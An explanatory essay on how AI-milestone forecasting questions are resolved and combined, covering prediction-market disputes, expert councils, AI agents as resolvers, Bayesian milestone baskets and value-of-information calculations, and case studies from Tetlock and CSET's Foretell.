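Polymarket used to let its own Markets Integrity Committee make the final decision on ambiguous questions. It now settles the AGI contract through UMA, a system no single company owns, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. An approved proposer submits an answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of UMA's cryptocurrency tokens. This prevents Polymarket from choosing the winner itself, but a token holder may also have a bet on the outcome.

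In the best-known dispute, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore what the BBC, the New York Post and others described as a suit to a NATO summit, and the market at first resolved yes. UMA token holders disputed this and the answer became no. a16z crypto reports that the reversal raised concerns about conflicts of interest. When enough money depends on the answer, people can disagree as much about an ordinary word like "suit" as about "AGI".

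The market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election is a closer parallel to the AGI contract. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders had to work out whether the market would follow "official information" or "a consensus of credible reporting". The AGI contract also mentions both kinds of source, making OpenAI's official information primary and adding that credible reporting "will also be used". ClearMarket notes that the contract has no tie-breaking rule. If most newspapers reported that OpenAI had declared AGI, and OpenAI's press office denied it, voters would have to decide whether "primary" meant that the denial settled the question.

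Uncertainty about the ruling matters most when the event itself is unlikely. ClearMarket put the price of yes at 12% in early June 2026. Suppose traders thought there was a 2% chance of a clear announcement and otherwise a 10% chance that voters would accept some ambiguous remark. The price should then be

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 0.12

So a price of 12% could come almost entirely from doubts about the resolver. Nobody can tell from the price alone whether traders expect an announcement or a dispute over how the question should resolve.

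Scott Alexander is less worried about disputes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, he gives his impression that disputed resolutions "were handled as well as possible", and he still trusts prices on major world events. That seems reasonable for a market on whether a government will fall, since it is usually clear whether the event happened, and a strange ruling is much less likely than the event. His view is less reassuring for AGI, because people disagree about what the word means.

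Tying the answer to one outside source reduces the voters' discretion but gives traders a reason to interfere with the source. One contract on the war in Ukraine relied on an online map, and somebody allegedly edited the map to change the result. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, wrote about an Iranian missile attack. Bettors demanded that he change his report to say the debris came from an intercepted missile, because an interception wouldn't have counted as a successful strike. The Nation reports that one of them, who had bet $900,000, threatened his life. Staff at evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI, which publish numbers that settle questions about AI, could face similar pressure if bets on those questions grew as large.

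Canceling a market doesn't avoid the problem either. Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, took $54 million in bets on when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran. When American and Israeli strikes killed him, Kalshi said it didn't allow betting on death, canceled the bets and refunded the money. Traders who had predicted correctly were furious, because the refund left them no better off than those who had been wrong.

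### Councils and surveys of experts

Some AI questions need specialists to judge them. Parallel tried to provide these judges by setting up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council around the time of its dictionary. Researchers with technical knowledge of AI volunteered to settle questions for any forecasting project that asked. Parallel launched the council in beta, planned to publish its verdicts in a database, and suggested drawing judges at random for each case if enough people joined.

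The council could have supplied the expert judgments that Parallel's question about the mathematics exam required, both on feats that nobody attempts and on results from substitute tests. For example, the methods behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, would very plausibly have produced a superhuman player of the board game Othello by 2020. If nobody built one, the council could still judge whether somebody almost certainly could have, using 2020 technology and a stated budget.

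Parallel describes two other uses for experts. They could decide borderline cases, such as how much human knowledge a program may contain before it no longer counts as self-taught. They could also give an opinion on questions that no event would settle, such as how promising a line of safety research looks after three years. The experts' opinion is then the outcome being forecast, so that opinion is useful only if it tracks something the asker cares about. A forecaster might do better by knowing which papers impress the experts than by understanding the research.

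Councils also have to last until their questions are due to be settled. Volunteers can promise to settle a question next year, but a question about 2040 needs an organization that will still recruit judges then, and a fallback in case it doesn't. Publishing verdicts helps because new judges can follow earlier rulings and forecasters can study them.

A survey spreads the decision over many more people. For example, a question might resolve yes once at least half the researchers in a named annual survey agree that AGI exists. No single judge could then decide the result, though it could still change by chance. With 400 random respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a rise from 48% to 51% might not reflect any change of opinion in the field. The wording of the survey could matter even more, as it did when AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks and others about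 occupations.

### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the answer

No resolver can tell a forecaster this year whether AI will have caused major dislocations in white-collar work by 2040. For forecasters who want feedback sooner, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing answer.

1. The organizers pick forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers, and assign them at random to two separate teams.
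2. Everyone gives a probability for the event, which the organizers can score in 2040.
3. Everyone also predicts the median of the other team's probabilities.
4. The organizers compare each prediction with the actual median, within days.

If Team B's median is 35%, a member of Team A who predicted 30% has a squared error of (0.30 − 0.35)² = 0.0025. A teammate who predicted 60% has an error of 0.0625, which is 25 times as large.

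The method resembles a newspaper competition imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, where readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, but forecasters aren't supposed to care what is popular. If Team B consists of careful people who study the evidence and report what they believe, the best way to predict their median is to study the same evidence carefully. When everyone expects this of everyone else, nobody gains by doing something different, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

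If all the forecasters expect the others to write 50% without thinking, 50% is the best prediction, and both teams get perfect scores for doing no work. They could also secretly agree on a number. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Randomly assigning forecasters to separate teams is a first step.

The main weakness is that the two teams may share a misconception, and rules can't remove this weakness. Suppose both read the same overconfident reports and settle on 80%, when the evidence supports 20%. They will still predict each other almost perfectly. A forecaster who sees the mistake will score worst, unless she ignores her own view and writes down what she expects the others to say.

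Karger and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the method with caution, as an imperfect substitute. They would trust it only where there is also evidence that it can reduce noise or bias, or predict outcomes that people can check. In their earlier work, forecasters' reciprocal scores correlated highly with their ordinary accuracy, at least over short periods. Nobody can yet know whether this holds over decades. Reciprocal scoring helps organizers compare forecasters while they wait for the outcome, but someone will still have to decide in 2040 whether the dislocations were "major".

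### AI agents as resolvers

The time people need to settle questions is a bottleneck, even for ordinary ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company FutureSearch tested whether AI agents could do the work. An expert with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to settle one of their questions carefully, so settling all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

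The agents started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and proposed 14,073 questions, adding resolution criteria to each. Other agents then rated every question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three were kept, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. Most were about politics, economics, courts and wars, and all were due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

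In January 2026, three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. The system answered yes to 436 questions and no to 1,058, and annulled five.

Bosse and colleagues then had an expert forecaster settle a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The agents had made four errors. They had wrongly answered yes once and no once, and had answered two questions that they should have annulled because the required data didn't exist. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

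Despite the low overall rate, the agents often missed questions that needed annulling, a weakness that matters for AI milestones. Three of the 100 questions needed annulling, and the agents caught only one. At the same rate, about 45 of the full set would have needed it, but the system annulled five. All five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents on their own would have answered every question, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. For one question about grants listed on a US government website, Gemini looked at the current page, saw a recent "last updated" date and gave an answer. Depending on its instructions, Claude either found archived copies of the page or recognized that it couldn't verify the claim.

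The agents also had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, with long PDF files, and with showing that something obscure had not happened. A United States attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, but officials could make five additions to a sanctions list without the agents finding any news of it. It would be similarly hard to show that no developer had secretly trained a model above some size.

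Metaculus annuls about 8% of human-written questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of 3.9% for the questions their agents wrote. The interval around that estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it includes the Metaculus rate. The comparison is also somewhat favorable to the agents, because their questions stayed open for less than three months, which gave sources little time to disappear, and the system had already discarded any question it predicted would be hard to resolve. Separately, outside forecasters reviewed a sample of 149 questions. They accepted about three-quarters, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

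The researchers sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI. A good record on court cases and trade figures is a reason to let agents resolve questions such as "Will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 90%?" It is much weaker evidence that they can judge whether a system "did not need" the people who worked alongside it. Even so, Manifold already lets an AI manage a small market about which laboratories will announce AGI, where a resolver built on one of those laboratories' models would have to decide a question about its own developer.

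### Changing a question after launch

Any resolver may discover that the criteria are faulty while people are still forecasting. If there are few forecasters and the stakes are low, the question writer can often correct the wording without upsetting anyone. Some markets reserve the right to change their terms at any time, which works if the question had a clear purpose from the start and traders trust the moderator. Otherwise, people who relied on the old wording can lose points or money after a correction.

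Gil describes a fairer option for websites that award points. The question writer closes the faulty question to new forecasts, scores the existing ones under the old criteria when it resolves, and opens a corrected question. Early forecasters keep what they have earned, and the asker gets forecasts on the better wording. Canceling the old question makes more sense when it is so incoherent that no answer would be fair.

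Forecasters can also help find faults. Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who spot flaws in its criteria. Augur, another crypto market, sold contracts that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Traders could use them as insurance, and a high price was a sign to everyone else that the wording was poor. But an earlier version of Augur let scammers profit by creating invalid questions.

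A bounty hunter could have improved the AGI contract before it opened:

> Will OpenAI state, in a document published on its website before January 1, 2027, 00:00 UTC, that it has created artificial general intelligence? Remarks by executives in interviews, speeches or personal posts do not count. A statement by the company counts whether or not it is true.

Under these terms Brockman's remark clearly doesn't count, and traders would have known that before they bet. Polymarket could hardly have added the same sentence about executives after he spoke, because that would have decided the dispute in favor of everyone who had bet on no.

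## What one milestone tells, and what several tell together

The answer to a milestone question is only evidence about the underlying claim, even when everyone accepts the resolver's ruling. Reaching the milestone is strong evidence for the claim if it would rarely have happened if the claim were false, and weak evidence if it would probably have happened anyway.

Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the ideal in a research agenda. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, writes *E* for an important event that has happened or is near, and *Y* for the milestone. An accurate indicator meets two conditions:

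P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1

A milestone should almost always occur if the event it is meant to indicate is near, and almost never otherwise. Dafoe warns that people may "game" an indicator by finding a way to reach it when the event isn't near. Researchers may also reach it for a trivial reason, such as happening to adopt it as a symbol, which can make the indicator noisy.

Milestones based on energy, compute, test scores and economic data all fall short of this ideal. But an imperfect milestone can still be useful, and we can calculate how useful.

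### From one milestone to a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most remote jobs by 2035. She is watching for one milestone, AI scoring 90% on a test of office work before 2030. She gives the milestone an 80% chance if AI will be able to do most remote jobs by 2035, and a 20% chance if it won't.

Out of 1,000 possible futures, the claim is true in 300, and the milestone occurs in 240 of those. The claim is false in the other 700, and the milestone occurs in 140 of those. The milestone therefore occurs in 380 futures in total, so if it occurs, the probability that the claim is true is 240 out of 380, or 63%.

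A shorter method uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the milestone occurs when the claim is true than when it is false. Here it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The forecaster multiplies it by her odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterward = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.3 / 0.7) × 4 = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.71 / 2.71, or 63%. If the milestone doesn't occur, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and her probability falls to about 10%.

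The two halves of Dafoe's condition matter in different situations. If a milestone occurs in 99% of true futures and 50% of false ones, its absence is more informative than its occurrence. Her probability rises only to 46% if the milestone occurs but falls below 1% if it doesn't. If a milestone occurs in 30% of true futures and 1% of false ones, its occurrence is more informative. Her probability then rises to 93% if the milestone occurs and falls only to 23% if it doesn't.

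### Three milestones and a shared cause

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2016), Tetlock recommended breaking long-term predictions into "Bayesian question clusters", sets of things one would expect to see fairly soon if the world were heading toward a particular outcome. For AI that disrupts labor markets, the suggestions included driverless Ubers by the end of 2017 and new feats like AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go.

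Suppose the forecaster watches three tests of office work, each with the same 80% and 20% rates. If the tests err independently, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. If AI systems pass all three, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Her odds become 0.43 × 64 = 27.4, which is a probability of about 96%. If they pass two and fail one, the ratio is 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4, and her probability is 63%, the same as after one pass. If the three tests always give the same result, the second and third add no information, so three passes also leave her at 63%.

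Real milestones usually fall between these extremes because one cause can trigger several of them. Suppose that in 10% of the futures in which the claim is false, the answers to all three tests leak into developers' training data, so AI systems pass all three. Each test keeps its overall false-alarm rate of 20%.

1. The leak accounts for 10 of those 20 percentage points. The other 10 must come from the 90% of false futures without a leak, so the false-alarm rate there is 0.10 / 0.90 = 11.1%.
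2. If the claim is false, the chance of three passes is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ = 0.101.
3. If the claim is true, it is 0.8³ = 0.512, as before.
4. The likelihood ratio is 0.512 / 0.101 = 5.06.
5. The forecaster's odds become 0.43 × 5.06 = 2.17, which is a probability of about 68%.

Each test alone is as accurate as before, but the chance that all three give a false alarm has risen from 0.8% to about 10%, so most of the benefit of having three tests is lost.

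| Tests passed | Independent errors | 10% chance of a leak | Tests always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 96% | 68% | 63% |
| Two | 63% | 85% | Cannot happen |
| One | 10% | 15% | Cannot happen |
| None | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10% |

In the middle column, two passes are better evidence than three, because a leak would have produced three passes, so one failure rules it out. This result assumes that a leak always affects every test, but it is a good reason to look for a common cause when every indicator suddenly agrees.

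Adding more tests of the same kind can't solve the problem. However many there are, AI systems will pass all of them in at least 10% of the futures where the hypothesis is false, so the likelihood ratio for passing every test can't exceed 10, and her probability can't exceed 81%. Two milestones with independent errors would raise her probability to 87% if both occurred, so using different kinds of questions matters more than using many.

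To guard against leaked test answers, the forecaster could replace two of the tests with AI companies' revenue and a supervised trial in real jobs. She would still have to check the new set for other shared causes. For example, leaked answers wouldn't affect revenue, training compute or data-center construction, but an investment boom could push up all three.

Milestones can also miss for a shared reason. If the claim is true but developers stop publishing results, every milestone that depends on their publications may fail to resolve yes. Suppose that, if the claim is true, there is a 10% chance that developers stop publishing, and each milestone's overall miss rate is still 20%. After three failures, the forecaster would give the claim a probability of 8% instead of 0.7%.

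Statisticians have studied the same problem for numerical estimates, such as several forecasts of one date. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate estimates whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another are worth

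*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98.

### Choosing questions that add something

This explains Tetlock's rule that indicators should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. Karger and colleagues also expect a well-chosen cluster to be easier to predict than a single indicator because it is less noisy, which is true to the extent that each indicator's noise has a different source.

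Under the second half of the rule, the forecaster should avoid correlation among the indicators' errors. Good indicators of the same outcome will still correlate with each other because they all track it. In the example, even the three tests with fully independent errors have a correlation of 0.32 with one another. The forecaster can check for correlated errors by imagining that the claim is false and one milestone has occurred anyway, and then asking whether that makes the others more likely.

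Logical overlap is easier to spot. If a model scores at least 90% on a test, it has also scored at least 80%, so the 80% question adds nothing once the 90% question resolves yes. Dafoe suggests covering the different causal routes to the important event. Bosse and colleagues use a similar rule in automated forecasting. They instruct an AI agent to split a forecasting question into subquestions that are "diverse and orthogonal", with answers that aren't almost certain in advance, and tell it that fewer than five is fine.

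### Value of information

Forecasters can put a number on how much a question adds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define its value of information as the amount by which learning the answer would change a person's belief, on average. They applied this to questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If *c* is the milestone and *U* the outcome of interest, the value is

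VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

where D measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is also the improvement a forecaster can expect in her logarithmic score from learning the answer. In the example with one test, a pass has a 38% probability and moves her from 30% to 63%, a distance of 0.234. A failure has a 62% probability and moves her to 10%, a distance of 0.121. The value of the test is 0.38 × 0.234 + 0.62 × 0.121 = 0.164. Learning for certain whether the claim was true would have a value of 0.611, so the test removes about 27% of her uncertainty on average.

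| Milestones in the basket | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|
| One | 27% |
| Two with independent errors | 45% |
| Three with independent errors | 59% |
| Three with a 10% chance of a leak | 52% |
| Any number that always agree | 27% |

The leak reduces the basket's average value only from 59% to 52%, a smaller effect than it had on the probability after three passes, because every combination of results other than three passes is still informative. A third question can therefore be worth adding even if it shares some errors with the first two. But the leak does the most damage when all the milestones occur, which is when somebody is most likely to act on them.

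Value of information also depends on how likely a milestone is to occur, so a high likelihood ratio isn't enough. A milestone that occurs in 0.8% of futures where the hypothesis is true and 0.2% of those where it is false has a ratio of 4, the same as the office test. But because it would rarely occur, it would remove only about 0.15% of the forecaster's uncertainty. Dafoe therefore prefers targets with a probability near 50%, since forecasters learn little when a set of very unlikely events fails to happen.

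Unlikely milestones can still be worth including if they would change someone's mind drastically. One forecaster in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be blocking large numbers of people from things like voting, moving freely or using their money. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question removed 25% of this forecaster's uncertainty, almost as much as the office test does in the example.

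Other measures would rank the two questions differently. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written forecasting questions, lists "impact", the absolute change in belief, as an alternative to measures of uncertainty. The office test changes the forecaster's probability by 25 percentage points on average, while the question about blocked voters changes the other person's by only 0.1 points. A logarithmic measure suits a study of tiny risks, where a rise from 0.1% to 10% matters a lot. For a claim with a probability near 50%, the change in percentage points is easier to understand.

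None of these measures accounts for what someone will do with the answer. Suppose a ministry will start a retraining program only if it thinks the claim is more than 50% likely. A question that could move the ministry's estimate from 30% to either 20% or 40% has some value of information, but neither answer would change its decision. The office test could change it, since a pass would raise the estimate to 63%.

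### Can anyone trust the weights?

The 80% and 20% in the example are guesses, so the 96% that follows from them is a guess too. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a review of forecasting methods, the best way to model one question's relevance to another is unresolved.

A study by McCaslin et al. shows how unreliable judgments of relevance can be. To shorten their list, they asked colleagues who knew the AI experts' views well to rank questions on the experts' behalf. As a check, they also kept one question due in 2030, chosen at random from the bottom half of the rankings. When the experts gave their own forecasts, that question ranked second out of seven. Only four experts answered it, so its high rank may be partly luck, but the colleagues' rankings were still a poor guide.

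A forecaster who relies on one milestone also chooses weights, because she gives every other milestone a weight of zero. With a basket, she at least has to state her assumptions, and others can then vary them. Suppose each milestone occurs in 70% of futures where her hypothesis is true and 30% of those where it is false. Three independent successes would then raise her probability for the hypothesis from 30% to 84%. With rates of 90% and 10%, they would raise it to 99.7%. She should be fairly confident in either case. Two successes and a failure would leave her at 50% with the first pair of rates and 79% with the second, so a basket with mixed results shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the weights.

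She can also check that her numbers are consistent. Suppose she gives the claim a 30% chance and the milestone 60%, and says that reaching the milestone would raise the claim's chance to 63%. The chance of both would then be 0.60 × 0.63, or about 38%, but it can't be higher than the 30% she gave the claim alone. McCaslin and colleagues' survey prompted people to revise answers that failed this test.

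Consistent weights can still be wrong, and the outcome that would test them may be decades away. As a partial remedy, Dafoe suggests choosing near-term targets that depend on causes likely to remain important, so that predicting them well is some evidence of predicting well over longer periods.

### More questions, less attention

A larger basket of questions takes more work, and forecasters may think less carefully about each one. McCaslin and colleagues began with 75 questions and recommended spending 20 minutes on each, which would have taken one person 25 hours. They instead asked for quick ratings, at about a minute per question, and used these to help choose 13 questions for closer study. The quick ratings predicted the careful ones only weakly.

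Writing questions also takes a lot of work. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* describes a three-year tournament run by FFI, Norway's defense research establishment, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions. The tournament took less than half a year of one researcher's work, and most of that went into producing the questions.

These drawbacks are a reason to keep baskets small. In the table above, the first independent question removes 27% of the uncertainty, the second another 18%, and the third another 13%. After a handful of good questions, time might be better spent improving those than adding more. Karger and colleagues want a set to cover the main routes to an outcome without overwhelming forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that future studies should usually turn only one or two ideas from each interview into full questions.

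### What the basket leaves out

A basket of milestones can look varied and still omit something essential. Test scores, compute and revenue come from different sources, but none measures whether people can control AI systems. If the basket is used to assess the claim that AI will make the world much safer, all three could rise while that claim became less likely.

Popular questions may leave the same gaps. McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from their interviews with AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% of the interview questions but 7% of the platform questions. Alignment, which concerns whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, accounted for 20% and 12%. People who build a basket from the most popular questions will probably give these topics less weight too.

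A single score makes such gaps harder to see. Suppose a claim requires AI to be capable, affordable and legal to use, and progress on these conditions is rated 100, 100 and 10 out of 100. The average is 70, although the law still blocks nearly everything the claim describes. The lowest rating is more informative than the average when every condition is necessary.

Dafoe's advice to cover each causal pathway helps with the gaps people can think of. A question writer can also describe a future in which every milestone occurs but the claim is still false, then add a question that would distinguish it from a future in which the claim is true. Neither method can reveal a pathway that nobody has imagined, so forecasters should be less confident than the arithmetic suggests, even with a carefully designed basket.

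### Choosing the evidence to suit the conclusion

An author can make AI look close by choosing milestones that are about to occur, or distant by choosing milestones that depend on slow regulators. The effect can be large even when each milestone is reasonable on its own. Suppose AI is not close, and each of 20 candidate milestones has an independent 20% chance of occurring anyway. Three milestones chosen in advance have a 0.8% chance of all occurring. But an author who waits to choose has a 79% chance of finding at least three that occurred.

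Publishing the list in advance prevents this, though the author could still choose three that looked promising at the time. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Tetlock recommended adversarial collaboration for questions with broad disagreement. Each side proposes indicators it expects to predict better than its opponents can. A side wins by predicting its opponents' indicators more accurately than they do.

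Neither side gains much by choosing easy questions, since its opponents could answer them too. The resulting basket also includes questions on which each side thinks the other is mistaken, which a single author would probably miss. However, a side might know a lot about something that has little bearing on the claim, such as next year's chip prices, so both sides should also state how much each answer would change their minds.

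### When an average hides a disagreement

Among the questions due in 2030, the one about AI systems blocking voters had the highest average value across the eight forecasters, at 3.6% of the maximum. But most of that came from one forecaster, for whom the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean in such a small group because an apparent outlier may represent a real faction. Using the mean is reasonable as long as readers can also see the individual scores.

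Two groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One question in the study was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AGI that passed alignment tests. If so, AI experts who were worried about extinction would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5. The eight forecasters, who were skeptical of the risk, would multiply theirs by 0.8, perhaps because they took this outcome to mean that nobody had built AGI of any kind. Both groups were small, so the numbers are uncertain, but averaging them would hide that the groups expected different futures.

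A common way to rate questions could discard this one. Karger and colleagues' Evidence Ratio is the gap between forecasters' average estimates with and without the milestone, divided by the average spread of their estimates in the two cases. If the averages are 20% and 8% and the spreads are 6 and 4 percentage points, the ratio is 12 / 5 = 2.4. When forecasters react to the milestone in opposite directions, the gap shrinks and the ratio falls.

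McCaslin and colleagues use a second measure, the value of discrimination, to find questions that bear on a dispute. This measure is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they expect to have after learning the answer. It is positive if they expect the answer to bring them closer together and negative if they expect it to drive them further apart.

The milestones in a basket can also give conflicting evidence. Suppose the forecaster watches a test, AI companies' revenue and a trial in real jobs, gives them equal weight, and sees two of the three occur. Her probability is 63% whichever one did not occur. If the trial fails, the test may have overstated what AI can do, and she should find out which parts of the jobs went wrong. If revenue lags instead, AI may already be able to do the work, and she should look at what is stopping companies from buying it.

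## Baskets that have been built and what they showed

People who build baskets pick questions that seem relevant and sometimes weight them, but few have tried to measure how much each answer should change anyone's mind.

### Tetlock's signs of a white-collar upheaval

Tetlock's *How much better can we get* lists five early signs of the AI-driven upheaval in white-collar work, whereas experts nominated three in 2015. The list probably changed after 2015, because Google did not announce AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol until January 2016.

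| Sign | What happened |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol in 2016 | AlphaGo won by four games to one |
| Driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas in 2017 | Uber was still testing cars with safety drivers, in other cities |
| Half of accounting jobs automated by 2020 | No; the US alone still had more than a million accountants and auditors |
| A robotics industry worth over $155 billion in 2020 | Depends on what counts as robotics |
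| IBM's Watson against the best medical diagnostician | No generally accepted win for Watson |

Estimates of the robotics industry's size differ several-fold, depending on whether they include only industrial robots or also drones, software and services. The choice of definition could determine whether the basket raises or lowers a forecaster's probability that the upheaval is coming. Suppose each sign has a 40% chance of occurring if the upheaval is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the signs occur independently of one another in either case. A forecaster who starts at 30% and counts only AlphaGo as a success ends at 21%. If she also counts robotics, she ends at 42%.

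Those rates are invented, and some of the signs deserve less weight. The Las Vegas sign could have failed through a trivial pathway, because Uber might have chosen another city for reasons unrelated to AI. The accounting sign is closest to the claim, but it required much of the upheaval to happen 20 years early. It would almost certainly have failed whether or not the upheaval was coming, so its failure is very weak evidence against the claim.

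The deadlines may also have been too early. The last was in 2020, before language models could do much office work. Anyone who took the failures as strong evidence would have become more skeptical shortly before the arrival of the technology on which most forecasts of office automation are now based.

The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a more general objection at the 2015 master class. Tetlock had proposed judging whether China was becoming more aggressive from a cluster of signs, including naval clashes, disputes over fishing rights, drone sales and defense spending. Levi pointed out that each event might be a brief response to particular circumstances, so together they might not show that China was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they wouldn't necessarily show this, and claimed only that they would shift the debate toward one side or the other.

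Tetlock wanted prominent commentators to join adversarial collaborations, but he saw why they might refuse. A famous pundit's admirers expect her to win, so the best she can plausibly do is keep the reputation she already has.

### Foretell's three versions of 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of Tetlock's idea on a website called Foretell, the forerunner of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It had about 1,000 registered forecasters in 2020, mostly graduate students. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started from two uncertainties, whether tensions between the US and China would rise and whether the AI industry would boom. These gave them three scenarios for 2025:

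- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise while the industry booms, and the Defense Department and AI companies are deeply divided.
- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms, helped by remote workers around the world.
- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy deteriorates, and AI companies depend more on defense money.

They left out a fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, because experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

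Page and colleagues broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and chose public statistics to stand for each predictor. Foretell's crowd then forecast the statistics. A forecast that trade will reach some number of dollars doesn't show whether anything unusual is happening, so they compared it with a projection of the historical trend:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

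For trade between the US and China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's final forecast was $510 billion, which is $125 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval gives a departure of −0.8. The division makes steady and volatile statistics comparable, because a moderate gap is more surprising in a statistic that usually stays close to its trend.

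In the October 2020 results, four statistics represented rising tensions. The departures were 0.9 for falling trade, 1.1 for fewer O visas (for people of exceptional ability) going to Chinese nationals, 0.5 for unfavorable American opinion of China, and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Their simple average is 0.6. Page and colleagues noted that someone who considered trade especially important could give it half the weight and the incursions a tenth, which would raise the average to 0.8.

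| Predictor | Average departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Defense Department spending on AI research | +0.2 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Commercial spending on AI research | +0.2 | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Falls | Rises | Not used |
| Remote technology work | +5.2 | Steady or falls | Rises | Not used |

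Page and colleagues read these results as a close contest between the two scenarios in which tensions rise. They did not calculate a score for each scenario, because they thought that, until they had more statistics, another round of weighting would magnify errors without adding insight.

The table shows why they were right to wait. If we average the departures for each scenario, counting those that go against the scenario as negative, Virtually Integrated gets +0.9, Tense Balance +0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. That contradicts Page and colleagues' reading. Without the row on remote work, Tense Balance stays at +0.3, Domestic & Securitized rises to +0.2 and Virtually Integrated falls to −0.2, which agrees with their reading. Remote work had jumped during the pandemic, and its departure was large enough to outweigh everything else in the basket.

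In a later analysis, CSET checked the first 16 statistics to be settled. The crowd's average error, in units of the confidence interval, was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the historical projection. The crowd did better than the projection on nine statistics, worse on two and about equally well on five. The actual figure for trade was $560 billion, and the crowd had expected too large a fall but was still closer than the projection.

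Remote work mattered here too. Roughly a third of the crowd's total lead came from one statistic, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, which departed from the trend by 1.6 when the crowd had forecast 1.7. The crowd did poorly on facial recognition because it expected funding and negative news coverage to follow their trends, and both fell well below them.

CSET urged caution because 16 is a small sample and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. CSET looked at earlier forecasts on the questions where this seemed most likely and found no material difference. The result is encouraging evidence that a crowd can spot changes a trend line misses. It doesn't test CSET's assumption that more remote work makes a Virtually Integrated world more likely.

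The passing of 2025 doesn't provide that test either, because the published forecasts were for much earlier dates. For example, CSET linked its question on remote software jobs to the 2025 scenarios, but the question used data available by October 2021. We can only compare the scenarios themselves with events. The AI industry boomed, and the US and China imposed tariffs and export controls on each other, so Tense Balance was the closest match on the two original uncertainties. But in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which doesn't suggest a deep division between the department and AI companies. Page and colleagues' shortlist of two included the best-fitting scenario, but this is weak evidence for the method because there were only three scenarios to choose from.

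### Using a crowd to settle part of an argument

In a 2021 study of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, CSET looked more closely at why people disagree. It interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in the relationship and divided them into those who expected it to improve over five years and those who expected it to stay the same or worsen. Both groups forecast a set of statistics, as did a crowd of nearly 400 people, who made more than 2,700 forecasts.

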